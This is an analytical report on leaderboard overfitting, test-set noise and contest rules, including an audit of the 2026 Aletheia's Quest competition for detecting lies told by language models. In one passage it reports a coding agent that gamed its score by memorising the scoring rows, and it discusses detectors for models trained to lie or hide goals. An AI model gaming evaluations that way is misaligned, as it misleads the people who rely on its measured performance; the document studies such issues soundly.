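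*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score, including those of private variants, and capping how many variants a provider can test at once, for example at three. Arena chose a milder rule. Its policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple variants but treats a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release. The policy does not give the number of votes required. If the early votes stay in the average, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. A benchmark with 100 fixed prompts gets no fresh votes, so a lucky score would remain until someone wrote new prompts.

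### Coding agents and submission counts

Human effort used to limit the number of submissions. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code could submit every ten minutes, or about 1,000 times a week. In the coin-flip example, that many submissions are enough to reach a public accuracy of 0.96 on 100 examples.

Research set-ups already give agents many attempts. *FML-bench* (2025) allows 100 steps per run, runs each agent three times and reports the best test-set result, which is somewhat inflated by the winner's curse. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites figures from MLE-bench, where agents enter 75 past Kaggle competitions. The best set-up won a medal in 16.9% of them, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts. Extra attempts clearly help, but these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better solutions rather than luck.

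Agents also differ in how they pursue a score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked unattended on software for processing recordings of Quran recitation. One frontier agent kept its solutions general even when that worsened its score. Another lowered its measured error by any available means, including memorising the rows used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in every run. Ranking them by that score alone would favour the second agent. The paper recommends evaluating such agents on held-out data by default.

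Restricting feedback may barely reduce agents' performance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested research agents based on Claude on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether a new model had beaten the previous best, as judged by a Ladder, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Giving the same agents the validation data itself could make them overfit. On 100 examples, one-bit feedback would be less useful because it would often be wrong for improvements of a point or two.

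Per-account limits are easy to evade when submissions are automated. In Zheng's analysis, the Ladder's error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a participant controls, so eight accounts double it. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets the same feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard. Organisers who expect automated entries need to verify who is behind each account and count all of a team's submissions together.

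## Interpreting rank changes between the public and private leaderboards

When a competition closes and the private leaderboard replaces the public one, some teams climb and others fall. On a small test set, chance alone can reorder most of the field. Large changes in rank therefore may not show that the leading teams overfitted to the public examples, although participants often take them as proof of it.

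### Measuring a shake-up

The usual measure of shake-up is the average number of places teams move between the two leaderboards, divided by the number of teams. If 50 teams move ten places on average, the shake-up is 10/50 = 0.20. It is 0 when no team moves, about 1/3 when the private order is unrelated to the public one, and about 1/2 when the order reverses completely.

The average rank change across all teams can hide changes at the top. If the public leader falls to eighth among 2,000 teams, the average barely changes, so organisers should also report how far the public top ten moved.

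Another measure uses scores instead of ranks. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) took the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores, divided it by the contest's range of public scores, and averaged over participants. Over 15 years of Kaggle competitions, the result was typically 5% to 10%, which they consider a good record. But the worst submission sets one end of the range, so a single broken entry can widen the range and shrink the figure. If public accuracies run from 0.50 to 0.90, 5% to 10% of the range is two to four percentage points, which on a close leaderboard could be as large as the gap between first and twentieth place.

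### How much movement chance produces

A team's public score is its true score plus an error from the choice of public examples. Its private score is the same true score plus a separate error. Let S be the standard deviation of the teams' true scores, and let E₁ and E₂ be the standard errors of a public and a private score. Without overfitting, only the true scores link the two leaderboards, so the expected correlation between them is

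S² / √((S² + E₁²)(S² + E₂²))

Suppose a contest has 30 public and 70 private examples, and the teams' average accuracy is 80%. Then the standard error of a team's public score, E₁, is √(0.16/30) = 0.073, and that of its private score, E₂, is √(0.16/70) = 0.048. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, the correlation between public and private scores is 0.0016 / √(0.0069 × 0.0039) = 0.31.

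That figure assumes independent errors, but real teams tend to fail on the same examples. If c is the correlation between two teams' results across examples, only a fraction 1 − c of each error variance affects the ranking. For c = 0.7, multiplying E₁² and E₂² by 0.3 raises the correlation between the leaderboards to 0.59.

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of R between the leaderboards gives an expected shake-up of arccos((1 + R)/2) / 180°.

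| Examples (30% public) | Spread of true scores | Correlation, independent errors | Shake-up | Correlation, c = 0.7 | Shake-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8 points | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

With 100 examples, 50 teams, a spread of four points and no overfitting, teams would move about 14 places on average if their errors were independent, and the public leader would finish around 16th on average. If c were 0.7, teams would move about 10 places on average and the public leader would finish around 8th.

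The leader's score would drop too. With c at 0.7, the top public score among those 50 teams would be about 0.93, and the same team's expected private score would be about 0.86. This is the winner's curse again, so a drop in the public leader's score is weak evidence of overfitting. The average gap between public and private scores across all teams is better evidence, because it doesn't single out a team for its high public score.

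In *Simulating Leaderboard shakeups to give some context* (2021), a participant in an AIcrowd contest scored one kind of model on 1,448 test records split 60/40, and repeated the experiment 100 times before the contest deadline. The scores on the two parts differed by as much as 10%, while first and twentieth place on the real public leaderboard were less than 2% apart.

### A test for one submission

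Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used a simple null model to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. It works in three steps:

1. Count the submission's mistakes on the public and private examples together.
2. Imagine splitting those examples at random into two sets of the original sizes, with the mistakes unchanged.
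3. The p-value is the probability that the two accuracies then differ by at least the observed amount.

Suppose a submission makes 20 mistakes on 100 examples, 3 of them among the 30 public examples and 17 among the 70 private ones. Its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. A random split would put six mistakes in the public set on average. The probability of three or fewer is 0.082, and the probability of nine or more, which makes the gap at least as large in the other direction, is 0.088. The p-value is therefore 0.17, and a drop of 14 points is unremarkable. (SciPy's `hypergeom` function gives these probabilities.)

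With two public mistakes, the drop would be 19 points and the p-value 0.053. The drop becomes significant only with a single public mistake, when accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.73.

All teams are scored on the same split, so testing 50 teams does not give 50 independent pieces of evidence. With c at 0.7, the average gap across all teams has a standard error of about seven points. Every team could lose seven points just because the private examples happened to be harder.

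Organisers can allow for this because they hold every team's answers. They can pool the 100 examples and split them 30/70 at random 10,000 times, keeping all teams' results on each example together. Each split gives a shake-up and an average gap. If the real values are more extreme than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Telling overfitting from a difference between the sets

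A gap between public and private results that is too large to be chance can come from adaptive overfitting or from private examples that differ in kind from the public ones. Submissions made without using the public scores, such as each team's first entry or a baseline that the organisers never tuned, help to separate these explanations.

| Check | Chance | Adaptive overfitting | Different kinds of examples |
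|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-splits | Often match the observed changes | Rarely match them | Rarely match them |
| Average gap | Either direction | Private scores lower | Either direction |
| First entries and baselines | No more than a chance gap | Much smaller gap than later entries | Similar gap to later entries |
| Teams with many submissions | No larger gap than others | Larger gap | No larger gap than others |

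These are tendencies, and the causes can combine. In the M5 Forecasting contest, participants predicted Walmart's daily sales. According to Bönisch and Losaria, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores and fitted the usual rise in sales in June, but sales did not rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while some teams that had not used the multiplier climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places. The tuning was harmful only because the private period differed from the public one.

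Random assignment prevents most systematic differences, but small sets can still differ by chance. *Observing Dark Worlds* (2013) describes a contest to locate dark matter in simulated skies. The public set happened to contain smaller clumps of dark matter than the private set, which made the public leaderboard harder and noisier.

### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification contests on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. For the 34 contests scored by accuracy, they plotted private against public scores, first for every submission and then for the top 10% by public score. Finally, they applied the null model to the four largest of these contests and to the rest.

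In all but one of the 34 plots, the public and private scores were nearly equal. As teams improved on the public examples, they also improved on the private ones. Among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores differed by about one percentage point in two of the four largest contests. The private scores were lower in one, as expected from overfitting, but higher in the other.

In most of the largest contests, small p-values were more common than the null model predicts. The excess was largest among the top submissions and smallest among teams' first entries. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that the model treats each submission as if it had its own random split, and that huge test sets make trivial gaps statistically significant. In a contest with 198,856 test examples and accuracies around 55%, a gap of half a point is about two standard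 errors.

They conclude that any overfitting typically amounted to less than one point of accuracy, even in a contest with 35,000 submissions. This is good evidence that ordinary participants do not behave like the coin-flip attacker in the previous section.

### The exceptions were mostly small

Five of the 34 accuracy contests had much larger average gaps than the others:

- In a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split between public and private examples was not properly random.
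- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only 7 people.
- One contest had a public test set of 90 examples.
- Two others had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues set these contests aside as outliers. That makes sense for a study of how machine learning normally works, but a safety competition with 100 examples resembles the outliers more than the rest of the sample. The public sets of the four largest contests ranged from 3,171 to about 530,000 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but note that a firm recommendation would need broader evidence.

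The large gaps in the outliers do not prove overfitting either. In the two contests with small private sets, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. Small sets make scores noisier, but they also make it easier for participants to work out which examples are public and fit to those. These effects are hard to separate using the scores alone. In the 30/70 example above, a single submission would need to lose 24 points before we could rule out chance under the null model, so a finding of "no significant overfitting" on such a set would be very weak evidence that there was none.

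In the contest with seven people, a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person would reduce the effective sample size from 4,000 to about 35. A safety benchmark with thousands of texts from seven source models could have the same weakness.

### A leader who fell to eighth

The Higgs Boson Machine Learning challenge of 2014 had close to 2,000 participants and a held-out set of more than half a million simulated particle collisions. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, attribute the drop to overfitting, and there is evidence for this besides the change in rank. The team had said that it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. When the organisers plotted the team's score against the share of collisions it selected, the public curve had a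 sharp peak that was absent from the private curve.

The large test set did not prevent this, partly because of the scoring rule. The score estimated how convincing a discovery of the Higgs boson would be, and it depended heavily on the small share of collisions that a system selected with most confidence. Far fewer examples therefore affected the ranking than the test set contained.

A later bootstrap study compared the leading teams on the private data. First place was secure. The teams in second and third could have swapped, but both were clearly ahead of fourth. A rank interval for each team would have shown which places were uncertain.

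### Films that were new to everyone

The cause of a fall is less clear in the SF20K competition of 2025, which asked AI systems questions about amateur short films. Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SF20K Competition 2025*, built the private set from films released during the contest, so that no model could have seen them in training. These are the five teams in the final table for the main track:

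| Team | Public accuracy | Private accuracy | Change | Place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&T | 55.9% | 58.5% | +2.6 | 1st to 4th |
| sudook | 53.1% | 65.3% | +12.2 | 2nd to 2nd |
| WXYZ | 49.0% | 65.7% | +16.7 | 3rd to 1st |
| eg | 46.6% | 53.5% | +6.9 | 4th to 5th |
| BASELINE | 40.8% | 59.8% | +19.0 | 5th to 3rd |

The rank changes add up to eight places, for a shake-up of 8/25 = 0.32. If the private order were random, five teams would have the same shake-up on average.

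Ghermi and colleagues say the public leader's fall in rank validates their design against overfitting. It might, but every score in the table went up, and overfitting alone would make private scores lower. Newer films could have been easier, or teams could have improved their systems before the final submission. The small-model track is evidence against the films simply being easier, because the scores of the four teams there with a private score changed by only 0.25 points on average.

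R&T had the smallest gain in the main track and the largest loss, 4.0 points, in the small-model track. Overfitting could explain this, since the team compared many models and subtitle methods on the public questions, but so could a system that happened to suit the older films. Running each team's earliest and final systems on both sets of films would help distinguish these explanations.

### Winning margins in medical imaging

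In medical-imaging contests, as in safety contests, expert labels are expensive and test sets are often small. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared two quantities for each of eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle. The "winner gap" is the difference between the best system and the one at the edge of the top 10%. The evaluation noise is the spread, across submissions, of the difference between public and private scores.

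| Result | Contests |
|---|---|
| Noise larger than the winner gap | 5 |
| Drop from public to private larger than the winner gap | 1 |
| Winner gap larger than the noise | 2 |

In five of the eight contests, then, chance could plausibly explain the winner's lead over second place and even over a system well down the ranking. The exception in the middle row was a contest on outlining collapsed lungs, where Varoquaux and Cheplygina attributed the drop to overfitting. The two clear wins came in contests on COVID-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves.

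The comparison is rough because its noise measure mixes errors from both sets. If the sets are equally large, the spread matches the noise in the gap between two teams on one set, which is the noise relevant to the winner's margin. With a 30/70 public/private split, the spread overstates the noise in a gap on the private set by about 29%. Some of the five contests could therefore have had a more secure winner than the table suggests.

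Published papers have the same problem. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated how likely it was that a paper's top method did not truly beat the runner-up. The probability exceeded 5% for more than 86% of the classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a medical-imaging conference, and 30% for 58% of them.

Scores can fall further between leaderboards in very small contests. Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, ran a contest to predict from scans whether a throat tumour was linked to the human papillomavirus. There were nine entries, and the 165 test patients were split into public and private halves of about 82 each. The public leader had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the public half but finished last on the private half with 0.52, barely better than guessing. The winner's private AUROC was 0.92. Even if only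 a fifth of the patients had been in the smaller class, a drop of 0.48 would be about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The split was random and balanced, so overfitting is the most likely cause.

Participants can also extract the labels deliberately. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a contest with 198 patients in the public set and scores displayed to five decimals. One participant used those decimals to recover every public label and shared the method, and several others then got perfect public scores. Two of the final top ten had done worse than random guessing on the public set. Public rank was therefore not a reliable sign of a system's quality in this contest.

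Bönisch and Losaria report that scores in RSNA-MICCAI, a brain-tumour contest with about 310 samples, were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions. When no team has real skill at the task, S is close to zero, so the formula gives a correlation close to zero and a large shake-up is the normal result.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the Ladder and on the Kaggle study, is more optimistic about rankings. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his essay, argues that the order of models tends to carry over to new data even when their scores do not. He therefore regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

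In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Similarly, scores can drop between a public and a private leaderboard without changing the ranking if the private test set is harder and lowers every system's score by a similar amount.

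In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) collected a dataset the same size as ImageNet but deliberately different, with unrelated categories and noisy labels from web captions. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although the top accuracy was about 60% instead of 85%.

Whether this helps a small leaderboard depends on the spread of true scores. The nine designs range from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, with an average gap of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of about 9. By the formula above, their scores on two separate sets of 100 images would have a correlation of about 0.8 even with independent errors. The broad order would survive, but two neighbours 3.5 points apart would be ranked correctly only about 70% of the time. In a contest final where true scores have a standard deviation of two points, the correlation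 would be about 0.2, or 0.45 if c is 0.7. Hardt's argument therefore applies much better to models spanning a decade of progress than to ten finalists using similar methods.

Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which ImageNet rankings did not fully carry over to smaller and older image collections, although accuracy on those collections still correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy. Their own experiment also gave every design the same tuning budget on the new data. Competition entries, in contrast, are tuned to the public set and are not retuned on the private set.

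Hardt does not extend the claim to current language-model benchmarks. Many of these combine numerous tasks into one ranking, so adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Models also differ in how much test-like material they were trained on, because each developer chooses its own training data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) notes that benchmarks for similar skills often rank models in contradictory orders, and finds much better agreement after fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. That is a sensible way to compare what models could learn to do, but it is of little use for a leaderboard of refusals, because further training can change how readily a model refuses, and users need to know how the released version behaves.

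## Auditing a real case, the 2026 Aletheia's Quest lie-detection competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build the best detector of lies told by language models. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false, and the organisers inferred that belief from what the model consistently answered when nothing pushed it to lie. Black-box detectors could use the conversation, further questions to the model and a smaller trusted model as judge. White-box detectors could also read the model's internal activations. The rules page, Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), announced a prize pool of $50,000 and a final ranking by average AUROC over hidden test datasets. The stated aim was that detectors should "generalize across both lying scenarios and model organisms". (Model organisms are models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave,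 here by lying.)

The public leaderboard was much narrower. The research group EleutherAI, which led it for most of the month, described it in a retrospective. The leaderboard used two datasets, Iris and Notus, each with answers from three model families, which makes six cells of 400 rows each. Teams could submit every 30 minutes. The ranking metric was balanced accuracy for the first three weeks and AUROC after that.

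| AUROC | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 |
| Standard error of the row above | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

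On the final day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards, scoring about 0.97 on the white-box board and 0.95 on the black-box board.

### The noise in one cell and in the average

The standard errors in the table come from the Hanley-McNeil formula with 200 lies and 200 honest answers per cell. The formula gives a standard error of 0.013 at an AUROC of 0.93. If the six cells are independent, the standard error of their mean is 0.005. EleutherAI's white-box score therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.936 to 0.954.

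EleutherAI does not state the class balance, but readers can check it from the published balanced accuracies. With 200 rows in each class, balanced accuracy moves in steps of 0.0025, so a score printed to three decimals can end only in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8. All 48 published values fit this pattern. If the 400 rows were split unevenly, some values would almost certainly end in 1, 4, 6 or 9.

Independence is harder to check. If Iris put the same questions to all three model families, an easier set of questions would raise all three cells together. The standard error of the mean would be 0.007 if cells from the same dataset had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.008 if they were perfectly correlated.

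### Which gaps exceed the noise

EleutherAI's account doesn't include SAIN's results for single cells, but a mean of 0.97 implies a standard error of roughly 0.004. The table below treats the two scores in each comparison as independent. This is cautious, because all detectors were tested on the same rows and comparing them row by row would cancel some of the noise.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors, independent cells | Same, if each dataset's cells move in lockstep |
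|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries near 0.945 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry over its black-box entry | 0.019 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| SAIN over EleutherAI, black-box | about 0.024 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| SAIN over EleutherAI, white-box | about 0.025 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| EleutherAI over SAIN in week three (balanced accuracy) | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

A gap of a few thousandths between two teams is noise. Even between two versions of one detector whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, a gap must exceed about 0.004 to be significant. EleutherAI reached the same view without this calculation and, near the end, stopped choosing between methods based on small leaderboard differences. SAIN's white-box lead is probably too large to come from the choice of test rows, even under the pessimistic assumption.

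### The final day of submissions

A paired test assumes that nobody used the test rows to build the systems. SAIN took the lead after what EleutherAI describes as a day of rapid, incremental improvements, and the rules allowed up to 48 submissions in a day.

Luck in picking the best of 48 entries would not explain the lead. If the entries were equally good and unrelated, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard errors, or 0.008, too high, and variants of one system would gain less. Adaptive overfitting, the gain from building on each lucky change, could add more. If each new version is no better than the last and has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the measured change has a standard error of 0.0016. A team that keeps every apparent improvement would then gain 0.0006 per attempt on average, or 0.03 over 48 attempts, which is more than the whole lead.

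This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that none of the changes helped and that lucky effects add up in full, which they can't quite do near the maximum score of 1. SAIN had also used a different kind of method, a fine-tuned model that needs only one pass over each conversation. That is a more plausible explanation than luck for a jump from about 0.90 to 0.97 within the last week. EleutherAI had also tuned to the same rows, making 26 submissions by the end of week two. Most of the lead would probably remain on fresh rows of Iris and Notus, but we can't tell from the public score how much.

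### The change of metric

Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on a detector's cut-off, so the two can differ a lot. On Iris, the baseline judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of 0.821. One of the organisers' probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) had an AUROC of 0.854 on Iris with Qwen and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, no better than labelling every answer the same way.

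The switch also changed which of the three white-box baselines ranked first. The follow-up probe led on balanced accuracy, by 0.555 to 0.538, and the mean probe led on AUROC, by 0.644 to 0.632. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but the switch could have reversed a close contest between two teams in the same way.

The organisers had a good reason to switch to AUROC, since their rules page had named it as the final metric before the contest began. Using it from the first day would have been better, because for three weeks teams had an incentive to tune cut-offs that would not count in the end, and weekly prizes depended on the public board.

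AUROC also doesn't measure how many lies a detector catches when it is set to flag few honest answers, which its users need to know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with an average AUROC of 0.906 on five older datasets. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught only 38% of the lies.

### One dataset decided most of the ranking

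As EleutherAI complains, the baseline judge had nearly solved Iris before any team submitted. It was close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI's white-box entry averaged 0.987 on Iris, so a perfect score there would have raised its six-cell mean by only 0.006.

The same limit applies to SAIN. Even with a perfect 1.0 on all of Iris, SAIN would need an average of 0.94 on Notus to reach its mean of 0.97, compared with EleutherAI's 0.903. At least three quarters of the white-box lead therefore came from Notus. Although the board included two datasets, the ranking among the leading teams depended mostly on Notus.

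A single cell can account for much of the gap between two entries. The organisers wanted to know how much access to a model's internals adds to lie detection. EleutherAI's white-box entry beat its black-box entry by 0.019 on average, but half of that gap came from Notus with Qwen, and the white-box entry did worse on Notus with Nemotron. EleutherAI found that asking Qwen to judge its own conversations worked very well, but this did not carry over to Gemma or Nemotron. The white-box track is also an imperfect test of the organisers' question, because entries did not have to use the suspect model's internals. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads the trusted judge's activations instead.

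### Detectors that reverse on new lies

The test's narrowness matters more because probes that do well on some lies often don't do well on others. EleutherAI trained more than ten probes, mostly on the organisers' development data, and repeatedly saw good results there fall to chance on the leaderboard. After the contest, it ran five fixed probes on a wider set of data. Each was significantly worse than chance on at least one dataset, meaning it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One of the organisers' probes did this within Iris itself, scoring 0.854 on Qwen and 0.338 on Gemma, the latter about six standard errors below chance.

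In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving report similar failures, with detectors based on activations or output probabilities doing much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

Black-box judges have a different weakness. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same "I don't know" reply to all of them. The replies couldn't distinguish lies from honest denials, yet three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of 0.82. With 60 questions in each class, the standard error is about 0.05, so the order of the three judges means little. A judge can thus detect lies about general knowledge by knowing the same facts as the suspect. This shortcut suits the factual claims that made up most of the development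 data, but would be little use when a model lies about its own hidden goals.

### What the hidden test added

The organisers, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, had planned for this problem. Their call for dataset makers, *Red Team*, offered up to $25,000 per team, plus computing costs, for new and harder kinds of lies. They told the teams to keep the data private until the contest was over. The final ranking used ten such datasets. Entrants also had to release their code, and Team JSR has published its exact trained probe with a checksum, so others can verify its result.

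Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detectors on the hidden data and compared them with the 30 published white-box entries. They could not run the two datasets called Hidden Goal, so they recomputed the ranking over the other eight.

| Hidden datasets | Rows | Lies | Best white-box AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoblast | 400 | 200 | 0.865 |
| Harm | 200 | 100 | 0.977 |
| GS-F and GS-M | 154 and 155 | 74 and 75 | 0.992 and 0.986 |
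| Blood on the Clocktower | 400 | 200 | 0.610 |
| AuditBench (three datasets) | 172, 176 and 182 | 26, 30 and 34 | 0.886, 0.945 and 0.946 |
| Hidden Goal (two datasets) | 200 and 189 | 152 and 139 | Left out |

The top entry averaged 0.868 over the eight datasets, far below the 0.97 on the public leaderboard. Overfitting may have contributed to the gap, but the organisers had also paid for lies that were harder to detect, and no entry did much better than guessing on Blood on the Clocktower. The best results on each dataset average 0.901, so no single detector was best on all of them. Al Zami and colleagues say that the winning white-box entry scored the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript.

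The hidden test is broader than the public one, but its scores depend more on which rows were chosen. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the top entry's mean, twice that of the public board. About two thirds of the variance comes from the three AuditBench datasets, which together contain only 90 lies. In the smallest of these, moving one lie from the bottom of a detector's ranking to the top would raise that dataset's AUROC by 0.038 and the ten-dataset mean by 0.004. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th, with a rank interval of 13th to 20th.

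Details of the set-up moved that detector by more than this interval. The starter kit dropped the suspect model's written reasoning before scoring. The detector would have placed 7th instead of 16th if the reasoning had been kept.

A software fault may also have affected some official scores. Many of the lying models consist of an ordinary model plus an adapter, a small set of added weights. According to the organisers' model card, *Belief verification (paper-faithful)*, one adapter in its original format would load no weights, so the software would run the ordinary model without warning. The published version corrects this. Al Zami and colleagues note that a July 22 fix to the starter kit leaves it unclear whether the official white-box runs on the Qwen models had their adapters switched on.

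### Sampling datasets and sampling examples

The standard errors so far cover only the choice of rows within each dataset. Because the contest aimed at new kinds of lies, the choice of datasets matters too. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gap between two detectors from one dataset to the next, and D is the number of datasets, then

SE²(gap) = τ²/D + SE² from the choice of rows

More rows shrink only the last term. On the hidden data, Al Zami and colleagues found that a standard probe averaged 0.784 and a detector built from role-play averaged 0.705. That gap of 0.079 is more than four standard errors if only the rows vary. But across the eight datasets, the gap ranged from −0.079 on Harm to 0.179 on one AuditBench dataset, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Treating the datasets as the sample gives a 95% interval of −0.003 to 0.162 for the average gap, so it is not certain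 that the probe would lead on further datasets of this kind.

Leading teams use more similar methods, so suppose τ is 0.05 for them. The choice of rows contributes 0.006, as it did for SAIN and EleutherAI.

| Datasets | Standard error of the gap on new kinds of lies | A lead of 0.025, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 1.5 |
| 28 | 0.011 | 2.2 |

SAIN's lead on the public board is thus good evidence about Iris and Notus but weak evidence about anything else. Two datasets are too few to estimate τ. EleutherAI's black-box entry beat the baseline judge by 0.005 on Iris and 0.329 on Notus. The usual 95% interval for its average gain on new datasets runs from −1.9 to 2.2, even though an AUROC gap cannot exceed 1. Even if two teams were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that one of them won on both datasets.

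The last row of the table matches the size of the test battery that EleutherAI built for its own use after small leaderboard gains stopped being informative. The battery has 6,168 rows across 28 datasets, an average of about 220 each, and covers factual lies, secrets, deliberate underperformance and agents that conceal what they did. This is a better use of rows than six cells of 400 for choosing a detector that has to work on unfamiliar lies.

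The formula assumes that the datasets are a random draw from the lies of interest, but neither the battery nor the hidden test was drawn that way. Several of the ten hidden datasets are also closely related, so the ten provide less information than ten independent datasets would. EleutherAI points out that an agent on a long task can mislead its user through omissions and slanted reports without making a false statement. The contest's definition of a lie excludes such cases, so adding more datasets built on that definition would not show which detector handles them best.

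## Setting the rules for final scoring, prizes and published results

Organisers can prevent most disputes about a close result by publishing, before anyone enters, the rules for scoring and comparing entries and dividing the prize money. If they write the rules after seeing the scores, even a fair rule will seem to have been chosen to favour the entrants who gain from it.

Three recent safety contests show how much the rules vary. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) gives the rules of a contest to find prompts that make African language models misbehave. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues) describes the 2025 SAFE challenge, in which programs had to tell real videos from generated ones. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to classify advertising in YouTube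 videos likely to reach children.

| Contest | Feedback before the deadline | Final score | Result at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| African challenge | 5 submissions a day, 50 in total (later raised) | Weighted mix of four criteria | Five prizes, from $2,000 down to $400 |
| SAFE, unaltered videos | 3 runs a day for 90 days | Balanced accuracy on a private set that included the public one | 0.86 and 0.85 |
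| ChildSafeAds | Leaderboard scores on the test set | Mean macro-F1 over three tasks, 503 videos | 0.735, 0.726, 0.708 and 0.702 |

### Before launch

The first rule to set is the metric, together with any cut-offs and weights. Organisers can check whether a metric is fragile by changing a baseline's answers one at a time and recording the largest change in the final score. ChildSafeAds would have failed this check. One of its three tasks had five labels, one of which, "other", applied to a single test video. Getting that video right can raise the label's F1 from 0 to 1, which adds 0.2 to the task score and 0.067 to the overall score, twice the gap between first and fourth place. The third-placed entry had the best scores on both other tasks, and an extra 0.067 would have put it first. Organisers can merge such labels or leave them out of the average, but then nobody gets credit for catching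 rare cases. Collecting more examples is better where the budget allows.

Next, organisers should announce the smallest accuracy gap that will count. On a test set of 100 examples, a lead of five or fewer examples can never be significant under McNemar's exact test, so 0.05 is a natural margin. A sponsor who wants to reward smaller improvements has to pay for a larger test set.

The split between public and private examples also has to be unambiguous. Zindi's rules page puts 30% of the test data on the public leaderboard in one place and 20% in another. SAFE's private set contained its whole public set, so teams had received feedback on part of the final test for 90 days. Including the public examples reduces sampling error but makes the result harder to interpret. On the seven video generators that SAFE had withheld, the runner-up had a higher average AUROC than the winner (0.91 against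 0.89), but the winner did better on the withheld real footage (0.95 against 0.90).

Each team should name one final entry. Zindi's rules let participants pick two and count the better private score. If a team's two entries are equally good but on 10 of 100 examples only one of them is right, the better score will on average be about 1.3 examples too high, which is more than many winning margins. Participants value the second pick as insurance against a faulty file, but a reserve entry, scored only if the first fails to run, would protect them just as well.

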